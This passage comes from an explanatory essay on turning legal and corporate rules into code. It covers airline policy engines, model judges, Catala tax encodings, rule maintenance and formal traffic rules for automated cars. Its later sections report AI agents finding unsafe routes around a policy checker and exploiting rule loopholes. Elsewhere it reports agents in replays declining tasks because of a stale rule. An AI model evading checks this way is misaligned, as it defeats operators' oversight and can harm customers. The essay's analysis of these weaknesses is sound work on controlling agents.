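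Hildebrandt argues that adding rules for more circumstances makes the decision tree grow without end, and that the tree always lags behind events a single open-textured word would have covered. If machine learning adapts the rule instead, she argues, the designer still has to fix in advance how the system responds to the model's output. For example, a car insurer's contract might raise the premium when sensors detect that the driver is tired, but somebody has to choose the level of tiredness that triggers the increase. A model also cannot learn from future data, and people change their behaviour once a prediction affects them. If the system draws its rules from labelled statutes and court decisions, the power to interpret passes to those who choose which factors to label, although the labellers may distort that choice through their own misunderstandings.

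People who encode law say that a formal rule does not have to decide everything. If a rule says that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character, the machine applies the "if" and a person decides what counts as "good character", so the term stays as open as it was on paper. Diver quotes Matthew Waddington, a supporter of rules as code, who says the aim is merely to highlight the logical structure that the drafter intended. Any use of that logic should remain traceable and "open to correction or appeal", as it is when a person follows it from the text.

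This answers Hildebrandt for terms that an encoder has left open and a competent person decides. It does much less for other terms. Fuller's truck raises a question about the meaning of "vehicle", which no encoder would have marked as open, and the payroll software did not treat "week" as open either. Diver also objects that if the people who write the code decide where a human may step in, they control both the reading of the rule and the "escape hatches" from it. He thinks the courts should make that decision, not the encoder.

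Hildebrandt allows that code can be acceptable if people can appeal against it on grounds such as unreasonable consequences or the circumstances of the case. A customer must therefore be able to challenge any atom, including those the encoder thought were plain facts. For example, a passenger whose flight is still at the gate needs a way to say that it has not flown, even though the engine treats the flight's status as a matter of record.

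### "Unless the user explicitly asks"

The airline policy in τ²-bench contains the rule "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it". Hong and colleagues list it among the minority of requirements that ordinary code cannot enforce, because somebody has to interpret what counts as an explicit request. "I want compensation for the delay" clearly counts, but "What are you going to do about this?" falls in Hart's penumbra, where it is unclear whether the term applies.

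Hong and colleagues suggest replacing the rule with a weaker but more precise one, which blocks the compensation tools until the user's response exactly matches the word "compensation". Here is how that rule treats some possible messages, next to a looser version that looks for the word anywhere in the message:

| The passenger writes | An explicit request? | Exact match | Word anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
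| "compensation" | Yes | Allows | Allows |
| "I want compensation for the delay" | Yes | Blocks | Allows |
| "Please refund my hotel bill" | Probably | Blocks | Blocks |
| "I'm not after compensation, just an apology" | No | Blocks | Allows |
| "What are you going to do about this?" | Disputable | Blocks | Blocks |

The exact version, which requires a particular word, is predictable but rejects nearly everyone who asks in a normal sentence, unless the agent tells them which word to type. But the policy forbids the agent from bringing up compensation first. Under the looser version, even a passenger who said she didn't want money gets paid.

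Both versions also check the wrong action. The policy forbids the agent to *offer* compensation, which it does by sending a message, but the engine checks tool calls. An agent can write "Would you like compensation?", the passenger can reply "Compensation", and every payment that follows satisfies the formal rule even though the agent has broken the written one.

A stronger rewrite forbids more than the original, so anything it allows is certain to comply. Hong and colleagues apply this to a different requirement, that the agent collect a customer's details before the details of the trip. They suggest changing the system's design so that two agents split the work in sequence. For compensation, the airline could take the payment tool away from the agent and put a request form on its website for customers to open themselves. It would also have to prevent the agent from raising the subject,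 for instance by giving it only prepared messages on delays. Nobody would then get an unprompted offer. But a passenger who asks the agent plainly for compensation, as the policy allows, would have to find the form, and somebody would have to read the forms.

The legal device of asking the user doesn't work here, because an agent that asks "Are you requesting compensation?" to settle the atom has already made the proactive suggestion. This problem is probably unusual, since a confirmation question before a cancellation, for example, does no harm. But it shows that an encoder has to read the particular rule before choosing a device.

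The remaining option is to have a second language model read the conversation and report whether the passenger explicitly asked. This keeps the original wording and can handle the hotel bill and the apology. Hong and colleagues recommend model judges for requirements that code can't enforce, but they stress that a judge makes a violation less likely and can't rule one out, because nobody can reason formally about what the model will do.

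### Models as interpreters

The value of the last option depends on how consistently models apply open terms. Hong and colleagues offer a little evidence from their own screening of papers. They had GPT-5-nano decide from titles and abstracts whether each of 413 papers proposed a benchmark, and one researcher independently labelled 100 of them. Kappa between the model and the researcher was 0.88, higher than the average between the human readers in Guitton's experiment, although the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. When the researchers later read the 301 papers the model had let through, they removed 11, or nearly 4 percent, because these did not propose a benchmark.

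That test was easy because "proposes a benchmark" has many clear cases and few borderline ones, and nobody wrote an abstract to deceive the model. An angry passenger has good reason to find words that the agent will read as a request and a supervisor will read as something else.

Agreement is harder when the term carries a value judgement. The tests of agents that Hong and colleagues reviewed apply conflicting standards of privacy. One requires an agent to ask permission every time before it shares private information. Another requires it to share confidential information in "suitable" social contexts and refuse in others, but the agent is not told which contexts are suitable. A model could follow either standard consistently and fail the other test.

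In the 2025 paper *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, Luxi He, Peter Henderson and colleagues, a group centred on Princeton University, argue that developers now govern models with principles in ordinary language, much as legislatures govern people, but without appeal courts or other institutions to keep interpretations consistent. They had a panel of models judge 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations. Two methods borrowed from law made the judgements significantly more consistent: revising ambiguous rules until the panel disagreed less, as an agency might revise a regulation, and telling the models how to interpret rules, as canons of interpretation guide judges.

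Making judgements more consistent is useful, because customers in the same position should get the same answer, but it doesn't necessarily make the judgements better. The five encodings of the dialysis requirement also ended up agreeing, but on a boundary that the model had picked.

The result also depends on which question the model is given. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a review of research on language about language, presents legal interpretation as a set of yes-or-no questions, in which a model might have to decide whether a rule covers wheelchairs or ambulances. It notes that many American judges start from the ordinary meaning of the words. But a model can, without contradiction, answer yes to one and no to the other of "Is an ambulance a vehicle?" and "Does the ban on vehicles keep out an ambulance on its way to a heart attack?" An encoder who writes the atom as "is a vehicle" has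 asked the first question, but the park keeper needs the answer to the second.

Some developers leave terms open on purpose. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that the company generally prefers cultivating judgement to imposing strict rules, and reserves firm prohibitions for a short list of extreme cases. It doesn't define words such as "good" and "ethical", and Anthropic asks the model to take them in their normal sense. Much like Hart, Anthropic reasons that people who write rules in advance cannot foresee every situation, and that applying a rule rigidly where it doesn't serve its purpose does harm. However, Anthropic has no parliament or court above it to settle what the terms mean, and the model itself interprets the document meant to govern it.

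*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* suggests a possible substitute for the courts, because Hart's system depends on recorded decisions as much as on rules. The airline could keep a file of disputed messages with a supervisor's ruling on each. Once a supervisor has ruled that "What are you going to do about this?" is not an explicit request, the judge model would receive that ruling with the next similar message. The company could then settle its penumbra case by case. A supervisor would have to read the disputed messages, and someone would have to notice when a new message only resembles an old one.

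### What the guarantee covers

Suppose the airline keeps the written rule and lets a model decide the atom:

*block* pay_compensation *unless* judge_says_explicit_request = true

The engine will never let a payment through unless the judge returns "true", whatever the agent argues and however moving the passenger's story is. But this guarantee concerns the judge's verdict, while the policy concerns what the passenger asked for. Like the proof that Catala's compiler preserves results, a proof that the engine applies this rule correctly doesn't prevent an error in the input from carrying through to the output.

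In an invented example, if the agent tries to pay 500 passengers a month who did not explicitly ask, and the judge wrongly answers "true" in 4 percent of such cases, the airline makes 20 improper payments a month. This assumes that passengers don't adapt. If a passenger tries ten phrasings, each with an independent 4 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about one in three. Real attempts are not independent, and a skilled passenger will probably succeed more often than this.

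The formal part of the system is most useful for limiting the damage from the judge's mistakes. Ordinary atoms can cap each payment at $100, allow one payment per booking and require that the flight was late. With the cap, the 20 mistakes cost at most $2,000. The engine can also make the judge's first verdict final for that conversation, so rephrasing the request won't change it. It can also record that a model supplied the value, so a supervisor who reviews a complaint knows which part of the decision to question.

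A formal rule can also accept "unsure" as a third answer from the judge. The engine can then guarantee that every unsure case goes to a person before any money moves. The airline has to choose how sure the judge must be. A high threshold sends more passengers to staff, and a low one lets the model decide more of the borderline cases. Whoever sets the threshold therefore settles part of the meaning of "explicitly" before any passenger writes in, which is the point Hildebrandt made about the tired driver.

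## What does it take to keep the code in step with the rules?

Sergot and colleagues reported that once the encoding of the British Nationality Act had grown to hundreds of rules, it was "largely a matter of luck" whether a change was simple or forced a major restructuring. The outcome usually depended on whether someone had chosen a convenient atom early on. The same article lists ease of modification among the advantages of writing rules as logic, which is hard to reconcile with that experience.

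The team worked from a fixed text, but in a system that people rely on, the text also changes. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *Isomorphism and Legal Knowledge Based Systems*, describe a program for staff who handled compensation claims against British Coal, the state-owned mining company. In a typical year the staff had to take account of 10 to 20 court judgments about British Coal, five about other employers, up to 20 new regulations, ten technical instructions and 10 to 15 changes in company policy. British Coal expected another 30 changes from other sources, such as doctors accepting that a substance causes dermatitis. The total was up to 100 changes a year, or about two a week, at unpredictable times. In *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems* (1992), Bench-Capon and Coenen argue that such irregular amendments had limited the practical use of legal software generally.

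### One piece of code for each piece of text

Their remedy is structural correspondence, which requires every piece of code to derive from one self-contained piece of the source text and never to combine several sections. A single section may still need several pieces of code. For example, a section that gives a right to anyone who meets either condition Q or both R and S becomes two Prolog rules.

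When an amendment changes a section, a maintainer can follow the link from that section to its code and rewrite that code. Nothing else should need editing. This works only if each rule means the same thing wherever it appears in the program. If a program runs through a list of tests in order, rewriting one test can change what the tests below it do.

*Hierarchical formalizations* (Routen and Bench-Capon, 1991) shows how code can stop matching the law. One British pension went to people who were over pensionable age on 5 July 1948, which meant 65 for men and 60 for women. In August 1978, an expert might have summarised the rule as "men over 95 and women over 90". A program containing those numbers would have been wrong within a year, because the people entitled to the pension kept getting older. Writing the ages as 65 and 60 on 5 July 1948 would have avoided that problem. But pensionable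 age is defined in a different section, and if Parliament changed the definition, nothing in the pension rule would show that it needed updating. The safest pension rule uses the term "pensionable age" and leaves the numbers to a separate rule for the section that defines it.

Marek Sergot objected that legislation is often a mess after years of patching, so code that copies its structure will be a mess too. Bench-Capon and Coenen accept that this is a serious problem, but reply that legislators will probably go on patching the same text. An encoder who tidies the law's structure has to work out the reorganisation again at every amendment, and the experts who check the code no longer see the layout they know.

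The evidence for these benefits is weaker than the argument for them. Bench-Capon and Coenen describe encouraging experience with one project but say that one case can't prove the method works. In the later paper *Isomorphism and Argumentation*, Bench-Capon and Gordon call the maintenance benefits "clear and proven" but cite no comparison of maintenance costs. They do mention a company that built successful commercial products on a similar idea and later became part of Oracle.

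### When one answer depends on many sections

Structural correspondence has a drawback when many provisions decide one question. Section 79(1) of Britain's Housing Act 1985 makes a tenancy "secure", giving the tenant extra rights, if the landlord and tenant each meet a condition. Section 79(2) subjects this rule to a schedule of exceptions and to parts of four other sections.

An encoder could put all the exceptions into one long rule for secure tenancies. That rule would give the right answers, but it would draw on text from all over the Act and need editing whenever any of that text was amended. If the encoder instead kept each provision separate, the rule for section 79(1) would be short and easy to check, but someone who read only that rule would misunderstand who has a secure tenancy.

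Routen and Bench-Capon prefer to keep the provisions separate and to encode section 79(2) as well, as a statement about the other rules:

```
SUBJECT-TO('79(1)', '89(3)')
SUBJECT-TO('79(1)', 'schedule 1')
```

If Parliament adds an exception, the maintainer encodes it and adds one such line. But the program then has to reason about its own rules as well as tenancies, so it is no longer a simple logic program.

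The same approach helps when an amendment changes what a word covers. One benefits rule treated people as blind if they had regained their sight within the previous six months. If an encoder added "a person who has regained their sight is blind", the program could derive that the same person both can and cannot see. One solution is to create a concept, "blind for the purposes of this law", and use it in place of "blind" in every rule. Routen and Bench-Capon would instead add a single statement that the program should treat such people as blind.

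Even with one rule per section, encoders make choices that can change how the program behaves. Bench-Capon and Gordon encoded some sections of German family law, under which close relatives must support each other unless an exception applies. They wrote three versions that all matched the text section by section but behaved differently. Suppose Max cannot afford to support his relative Gertrude. In one version, his lack of money is an argument against the duty that conflicts with the argument for it, so the program cannot establish whether he has the duty. In another, his lack of money switches off the general rule, so there is no conflict. A maintainer who adds a new exception therefore has to know which style the earlier encoders used.

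The second style also adds cross-references that are not in the statute, and these can go out of date too. In the printed code, the exceptions switch off a rule called R1, but the general rule is labeled R3a. Presumably somebody renumbered the rules and missed four of the references.

### Code beside the article

A Catala file follows the structure of the legal text, with each article's code directly beneath the article itself. Programmers call this literate programming. Catala's *Tutorial* claims that when the text changes, "knowing where to update the code is trivial".

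The tutorial's example shows that encoding one article can require changes to the code for others. It encodes an invented tax code one article at a time. Article 1 sets the general tax, Article 5 has a separate calculation for people without children, and Article 6 exempts people earning less than $10,000. A childless person on a low income falls under both 5 and 6, so the encoder has to specify which article prevails. This means going back to add labels to the code for Articles 1 and 5, although their text hasn't changed. The tutorial treats the ranking as a legal decision and advises programmers to call the team's lawyer when two articles conflict.

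Some code also has no corresponding article. The definitions of the basic data, such as a person's income and number of children, go in a separate section at the start. If an amendment makes the tax depend on age, the encoder also has to add age to that section.

French agencies' existing systems are much harder to update. Besides the family benefits fund's millions of lines of COBOL, Merigoux lists three income-tax programs in different parts of the tax administration, with about 100,000, 50,000 and 30,000 lines, each in a different language. Tax law changes every year, and one article may correspond to rules in several parts of a program, so the maintainers have to find them all before they can update the code. An excerpt from the largest income-tax program calculates the base for a late-filing penalty by multiplying amounts by flags that are one or zero and adding up the products, without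 mentioning any article of law.

Merigoux proposes to keep one Catala file as the only version people edit. The compiler would turn it into C for mass calculations, JavaScript for public simulators and R for economists' models, so maintainers would make each amendment only once. The file gets long, however. For housing benefits, adding the code turned 106 pages of law into a 285-page document.

Because the file contains the text of the law, a program can also compare each copied article with the official database and list the articles whose wording has changed. The Catala project maintains a toolkit for working with French legislative texts, CatalaLang's *catleg* (2023). Comparing the wording can't detect when a court changes what an article means. Catala allows encoders to include court decisions as source texts, but somebody has to notice the decision and add it.

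### A threshold changes on 1 January

Suppose the legislature in the Catala tutorial raises the Article 6 threshold from $10,000 to $12,000 for income earned from 2027 onwards. Lena has no children and earns $11,000 in both 2026 and 2027. Her tax rate is 20 percent, so she owes $2,200 for 2026 and nothing for 2027.

If the maintainer simply replaces 10,000 with 12,000, the program is correct for 2027. But Lena files her 2026 return in April 2027, and the program tells her that she owes nothing. To prevent this, the maintainer has to keep both numbers and the dates for which each is valid. In simplified notation:

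```
limit = $10,000   if income_year <= 2026
limit = $12,000   if income_year >= 2027

income_tax = $0   if income < limit
```

Catala gives some protection against mistakes here. If the maintainer types 2028 in the second line, no limit applies to 2027, and the program stops at the first 2027 case instead of calculating the wrong tax. The file should also keep the old wording of Article 6, because nobody can check the first line without it.

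The maintainer also has to pick the right date. Here the amendment refers to the year someone earned the income. If it specified only that it "takes effect on 1 January 2027", someone would have to decide whether it covers 2026 income the tax office assesses in 2027.

Old versions of a law can matter for decades. The British Nationality Act made William a citizen partly because he had the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971 "as then in force", meaning immediately before 1 January 1983. A program that decides today whether one of his children is a citizen needs that version of the Immigration Act, not the current one.

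Retroactive changes need a second date. Suppose that in June 2027 the legislature extends the higher threshold to 2026 income. Lena paid $2,200 in April, and she is now due a refund. The maintainer could change the years in the code, and the program would then correctly calculate that she owes nothing for 2026. But if an auditor later asks why the tax office charged her in April, the program can't explain it. The records therefore have to show both the period that each limit covers and when it became law:

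| Limit | Applies to income from | Law since |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Before 2027 | Original Act |
| $12,000 | 2027 | November 2026 |
| $12,000 | 2026 | June 2027 |

When the program uses only the first two rows, which were the law in April, it reproduces the $2,200. When it uses all three and applies the later law where two rows overlap, it calculates the refund. Database designers call records with both kinds of date bitemporal.

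After each change, maintainers run regression tests, which are stored cases with known answers. For this amendment they might use:

| Income year | Income | Correct tax |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| 2026 | $11,000 | $2,200 |
| 2027 | $11,000 | $0 |
| 2027 | $12,000 | $2,400 |

The case in the first row exposes an error in the tutorial. Article 6 exempts people who earn *less than* $10,000, but the tutorial's code exempts anyone who earns $10,000 or less, so it would charge this person nothing. The test finds the error only if somebody worked out the $2,000 from the article. A team that created its tests by running the old program would have recorded $0 as the correct answer, and the test would fail if anyone fixed the mistake.

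Merigoux also points out that test cases rarely cover all the exceptions and take a lot of work to maintain, since many of the answers change whenever the law does. For a broader check, the maintainer can use a solver to search for any case before 2027 in which the old and new programs give different answers. If there is none, the amendment hasn't changed any results for that period. From 2027 on, the answers should differ only for incomes between $10,000 and $12,000.

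### Rules for agents go stale

An airline's policy engine needs dated rules for the same reason. Suppose the airline cuts its free-cancellation period from 24 hours to 12 for bookings made from 1 March. A passenger who booked at 20:00 on 28 February asks to cancel 14 hours later. She booked under the old terms, so she should pay nothing, but an engine that stores only the number 12 will charge her. The agent's prompt also needs both periods, or the agent will tell her the wrong thing.

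The best evidence on how rules for agents age comes from coding agents, which read files of standing instructions before they start work. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites a study of 1,867 software repositories in which these files grew by an average of 226 percent over their lifetimes, and developers were less likely to delete older instructions. In a survey of 99 practitioners, 78 percent said they changed the rules to correct AI errors, most often by adding prohibitions. A company's usage policy could easily grow in the same way, with a new rule after each embarrassing incident, though perhaps more slowly if the legal department has to approve each change.

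Hassanzadeh Aliabadi followed one such set of rules for six weeks in September and October 2026. Three AI tools worked daily on a repository of personal records, including job applications and language study. Whenever an agent made a mistake that might recur, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a written rule or an automatic check. Nothing removed old rules automatically. The rule text grew from 4,921 to 17,366 words in 18 days. A manual clean-up then cut it by about a third, but over the next three weeks it grew by another 27 percent.

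Documentation that no longer matched the files it described was the most common of the 118 recorded failures, with 48 cases. That count depends on how thoroughly people searched, since audits on a single day found 35 of the 48. But the problem kept returning in new forms. After Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check for one kind of stale statement, another kind appeared within nine days.

The study also tested whether a language model could find stale statements by itself. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the best of the three models, found about half of 47 known stale statements in a single run, and all nine runs by the three models missed the same 12. The models raised few false alarms. Sonnet 5.5 did better on the 20 errors that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had planted, finding 80 percent of them, so a company that tests its auditing model on planted errors will probably overestimate how well it finds real ones.

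Rules can also go out of date because the model improves. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures with and without the fix for each. Sonnet 5.5 finished four of the tasks, and in three the failure did not occur even without the fix. In the fourth, agents added a new file but left old totals in the documentation in all three runs without the automatic check, and in neither of the two completed runs with it. The older Sonnet 4.5 overestimated how long a task would take in two of three runs, both with and without a written rule about this.

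Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made each rule necessary and repeating the test after an upgrade. The 30 main replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. But three clean runs are weak grounds for deleting a rule. A model that makes a certain mistake in one run out of ten has a 73 percent chance (0.9³) of avoiding it in three runs. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi acknowledges this, and also notes that no run reached the destructive command that one guard was there to block, so the test can't show whether that guard is still needed. For rare but serious mistakes, keeping an unnecessary rule usually does less harm than removing a necessary one.

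The replays had the same problem with dates as Lena's tax return. They restored the files to their earlier state, but the agents read the current date from the computer's clock. Old deadlines therefore looked imminent, and in seven of the 30 runs the agent declined the task because of a rule about focusing on urgent work.

### When a tool changes under the rule

Statutes have no close equivalent to a third kind of change, which is to the agent's tools. The checker in the Cedar pipeline rejects rules that don't fit the schema built from the tool descriptions. After a tool update, the company can rebuild the schema and check the existing rules again. This catches some changes and misses others:

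| Change to the airline's tools | Does the schema check notice? | Effect if nobody updates the rules |
|---|---|---|
| A field that a rule uses disappears | Yes | The checker rejects the rule before it goes live |
| cancel_reservation becomes cancel_booking | Only if the schema lists the valid tool names | The rule on flown flights never applies |
| The status "flown" becomes "landed" | Only if the schema lists the valid statuses | The rule on flown flights never applies |
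| A new tool cancels single flights | No | No rule covers the new tool |
| Refund amounts change from dollars to cents | No, because both are numbers | A cap of 100 blocks every refund over $1 |

The second of these changes could break the sample airline rule, because the rule compares the tool's name with a text string. A check of data types alone won't catch a string that matches no tool, since it is still valid text.

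Whether anyone notices depends on the engine's default. If the engine blocks any action that no rule permits, renaming the cancellation tool stops every cancellation, and customers will soon complain. If it allows any action that no rule forbids, the agent starts cancelling flown flights, and the error may go unnoticed. The company can catch this by counting how often each rule fires. A rule that blocked 30 cancellations a month and blocks none after an update needs checking.

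One guard in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository checked for the exact wording of a command that discards unsaved work, so it missed the command when other options came before the key words. It also blocked a harmless edit to a document because the edit quoted a forbidden command.

### Regenerating the rules

If a model wrote the rules, a company could have it rewrite them after every change instead of ever editing them by hand. This takes little effort, but somebody still has to find out what changed.

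Suppose the airline changes only the free-cancellation period, and a model then rewrites every rule from the new policy. The policy's sentence about flights already flown hasn't changed, but the model now writes a rule that compares the scheduled departure time with the current time instead of checking the flight's status. A passenger whose delayed flight is still at the gate then can't cancel, although nobody at the airline decided that. This risk is realistic because the model Hall and Eiers tested did not always produce equivalent rules from the same sentence.

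Regenerating the code can also undo corrections. If somebody fixes a faulty rule by hand, such as Mondl and colleagues' early rule on urgent orders, a model that generates it again from the same policy sentence may repeat the mistake. The team has to keep the failed case as a regression test or make the sentence clearer.

With structural correspondence, a tag on each rule shows which sentence it came from, so the company can regenerate only the rules whose sentences changed. Suppose it has 60 rules, a reviewer needs five minutes for each, and the policy changes 100 times a year, as often as British Coal's rules did. Reviewing every rule after every change would take 500 hours a year. If an average change affects two rules, reviewing only those would take about 17 hours.

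The reviewer still has to be good at finding errors, and neither the law students who checked Catala code nor the models that audited documentation did so reliably. A solver can help by listing cases where the old and new rules differ, so that the reviewer judges what happens to a particular passenger instead of reading code. It should also compare the rules that nobody meant to change. If one of those now gives a different answer, either the old version or the new one encodes the policy sentence incorrectly, and somebody with the authority to interpret the policy has to decide which.

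## What is different when the rule binds an AI agent?

Traffic law for automated vehicles is the closest that legal encoding has come to a policy engine. Legislatures write the rules and courts interpret them, but a machine has to obey them while it acts. A United Nations regulation requires automated lane-keeping systems to comply with the traffic rules of the country they drive in, so manufacturers have to show that their software follows texts written for people. Sometimes the driver is a language model, as in *SanDRA* (2025), which checks the model's driving decisions against formal versions of German traffic rules, much as an airline's policy engine checks its agent.

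### A safe distance in metres

German law requires drivers, as a general rule, to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, made this exact for motorways. They combined the German regulations with an international convention, court decisions and lawyers' advice, and rewrote each rule as a precise sentence that a lawyer could check. Then they defined the atoms and wrote the formula. In words, it requires that whenever another vehicle is ahead in the same lane, and has not cut in during the last three seconds, the car keeps at least this distance:

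safe distance = v² / 2b − u² / 2c + v × t

v is the car's speed, b is its maximum braking rate and t is its reaction time, while u and c are the speed and maximum braking rate of the vehicle ahead. The first term is the car's braking distance, the second is the other vehicle's braking distance, and the third is how far the car travels before it reacts.

In their tests, the researchers set the car's braking (b) at 10 m/s², the braking of the vehicle ahead (c) at 10.5 m/s² and the reaction time (t) at 0.3 seconds. If both vehicles are doing 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), the safe distance is 38.6 − 36.7 + 8.3, or about 10 metres. A reaction time of one second would make it about 30 metres. If worn tyres cut the car's braking to 8 m/s², it would be about 20 metres with the 0.3-second reaction time. The paper labels these values "user-defined" and cites no statute or judgment for them, so the engineers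 chose the numbers that determine the legally required distance.

Maierhofer and colleagues defend precise traffic rules for automated cars. They argue that traffic rules are vague because courts often have to judge cases with little evidence, whereas an automated car records everything around it. Better evidence removes that reason for vagueness, but not the one Hart gave, that drafters cannot foresee every case.

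When the researchers applied their rules to recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles on real motorways, only 63 percent had kept the safe distance, even though the formula's 0.3-second reaction time is generous to a human driver. Only 37 percent had obeyed all the rules tested. Many drivers may follow too closely, or the law may allow more leeway than the formula. The test cannot show which explanation is right, because no lawyer judged the same recordings.

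The formula also leaves out most of what "as a general rule" covers. Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, working with a carmaker and a law firm, tried to include it in a paper in Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (eds., 2023), *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*. They could not list every exception, so they wrote two versions of the rule. The first is for certifying compliance and exempts only vehicles in a convoy. The second is for certifying violations and also exempts cars moving at 10 m/s or less, since cars pulling away in a queue are close together. A car following another closely at 5 m/s therefore can't be certified as either complying with the rule or violating it.

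The team encoded 111 rules using more than 600 terms. Fewer than 60 of these terms lacked a full definition, and about half of those were vague legal concepts. But many rules share the same terms, so only 62 percent of the encoded rules were complete. The distance rule, for example, was incomplete because braking depends on the road surface, tyres, weather and temperature.

Encoders also leave things out when they choose their sources. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) notes that an earlier analysis based on the international convention did not cover the zipper merge, in which cars from two lanes take turns, because the convention does not contain it. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff list nine earlier papers that encoded traffic rules, only two of which drew on court decisions and feedback from lawyers.

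### "Can safely overtake"

Queensland's rule 140 forbids a driver to overtake unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can safely overtake. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2023), in *Driving Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicle According to Queensland Overtaking Traffic Rules*, encoded the state's overtaking rules in defeasible deontic logic, the kind of logic the Australian copyright assistants used. Simplified, rule 140 becomes:

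```
r140:       => [F] overtake
exception:  clear_view & can_safely_overtake => [P] overtake
exception >> r140
```

The first line forbids overtaking, the second permits it under two conditions, and the third ranks the permission above the ban. The logic handles the word "unless" neatly, but deciding whether the atom can_safely_overtake is true still requires difficult judgement.

To test their treatment of such terms, the researchers compared the program's verdicts with those of drivers and driver trainers on 40 overtaking manoeuvres. People agreed with the program about 85 percent of the time in clear cases and 59 percent in borderline ones. Bhuiyan and colleagues consider this promising, because people should split roughly evenly on a truly borderline case. Comparing the results with an even split is a fair way to test whether the cases were borderline, but a car still has to overtake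 or stay behind. The researchers also acknowledge that only the courts, not drivers, can settle what the rule means.

The encoding of rule 141 printed in the same workshop volume contains a familiar kind of error. The rule lets a driver pass a stationary vehicle on the left if it is safe, but the code reuses an atom from another exception and permits this only if the vehicle "can be safely overtaken in a marked lane". On a road without lane markings, the program would forbid passing a broken-down car on the left, which the law allows.

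### Blocking an action and requiring one

Most legal encodings calculate what somebody is entitled to from supplied facts. A rule for an agent only has to allow or block an action, which makes some things easier. The engine can block a $5,000 refund as too large without calculating the right amount. It can also deliberately err on the side of caution. An airline could copy the German team and write two versions of an unclear rule, so that the engine allows what clearly complies, blocks what clearly doesn't and sends the rest to a person. A benefits program that errs towards refusal denies people money they are owed, but holding an agent's doubtful deletion until someone has reviewed it usually causes only a delay.

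However, a program that can only block actions cannot enforce a duty to act. If another vehicle cuts in, the automated car has done nothing wrong, but it must restore the safe distance within three seconds. The breach would consist of carrying on as before, so there is no action to block. Similarly, an airline's policy might require its agent to tell passengers about a cancelled flight within an hour. If the agent does nothing, it makes no tool call and the engine has nothing to check. The airline needs a separate monitor that tracks the time and alerts somebody.

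### Preventing a breach or punishing it afterwards

Traffic law mostly works after the event, when the police or a court may penalize a driver for what they did. Some of the first encodings of traffic law for automated vehicles were also designed for assigning liability. Rizaldi and Althoff wrote *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* to settle who is liable when two automated cars collide. They argue that a car cannot be held responsible if engineers can prove that it always satisfies the rules.

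A system that judges afterwards can excuse a breach. A driver who crosses a solid line to get around a fallen tree has probably done the right thing, and an officer who saw it would understand. Engineers have had to add this tolerance to the code. Bhuiyan and colleagues describe an earlier system that relaxes the ban on crossing solid lines when safety requires it. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) covers methods that rank the rules and relax the less important ones when necessary.

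*Mind the Gaps* (2025), which encodes the junction rules of the British Highway Code, notes that breaking a rule containing "MUST" or "MUST NOT" is an offence, while most of the other rules describe how a good driver behaves. Software that blocked every departure from the Code would therefore be stricter than the law.

The Cedar engines described earlier have no such ranking, so a forbid rule blocks an action no matter how good the reason for taking it. In a hospital, such a rule could delay an urgent prescription because nobody has confirmed the patient's date of birth. The hospital could let a named clinician override the block and review each override the next day, which would restore the law's approach for the cases that need it.

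Even so, the case for prevention is stronger for agents than for drivers. Many of an agent's actions are irreversible. Dantas and colleagues give the examples of a wrong medication recommendation and an unauthorised payment. Fear of losing a licence also deters drivers but not agents. A court can fine the company that runs the agent, but the company then needs some way to control what the agent does when no one is supervising it, which the engine provides. A faulty agent can also repeat one mistake many times, as the Robodebt program did.

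These reasons apply mainly to serious or irreversible actions. For an agent that drafts internal reports, a weekly review would probably do less harm than a strict engine. Obeying every rule also does not guarantee safety. In *Issues with Rules for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Botham and Ellims (2020) question whether a vehicle that follows the rules of the road is always operating safely among human drivers. They start by asking what a "lane" is.

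### Keeping to the letter

An AI agent may look for ways around its rules, because its developers train it to finish tasks and a blocked call gets in the way. People look for loopholes in laws too, but most encoders of benefits rules can assume that the calculator itself won't.

An optimising system naturally ends up at the limit of what the rules allow. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) allows this by design. Its method measures how far each vehicle is from breaking a rule and lets vehicles pursue their own objectives as long as they meet the legal requirements, without rewarding extra caution. A car whose objective is to arrive early may then settle at the minimum legal distance, say 10 metres. This is harmless if the formula captures the law's purpose. But if the engineers have guessed the reaction time wrongly, the car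 will drive for hours at the wrong distance, while a human driver would usually leave some room.

Suppose an airline forbids changes to basic-economy bookings but lets any customer pay to upgrade. A customer asks the agent to move a basic-economy flight to Friday. The agent upgrades the booking, changes the date and bills the customer. Each tool call complies with the policy. The agent has defeated the rule if the airline wanted to stop cheap tickets from being flexible, but has served the customer well if the airline only wanted to be paid for flexibility. The engine can't distinguish these cases because the rule doesn't record what the airline intended.

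The best measured example of agents getting around checks comes from a study that Dantas and colleagues review. The researchers added a checker to agents that handled customer transactions on τ-bench, the test that includes the simulated airline. The checker blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes. This doesn't show that the agents set out to evade the rules, since an agent that receives a refusal tries something else, which may be unsafe in a way the checker misses.

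Dantas and colleagues stress that the finding rests on one study and needs replication. Hong and colleagues' checks did no such damage on the successor to the same test. The damage probably depends on the models, how much of the policy the checks cover, and whether a refusal points the agent towards a permitted alternative. A company should count the tasks its agent finished correctly without breaking the policy at any step, as well as the unsafe actions the engine blocked.

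### Actions that no rule lists

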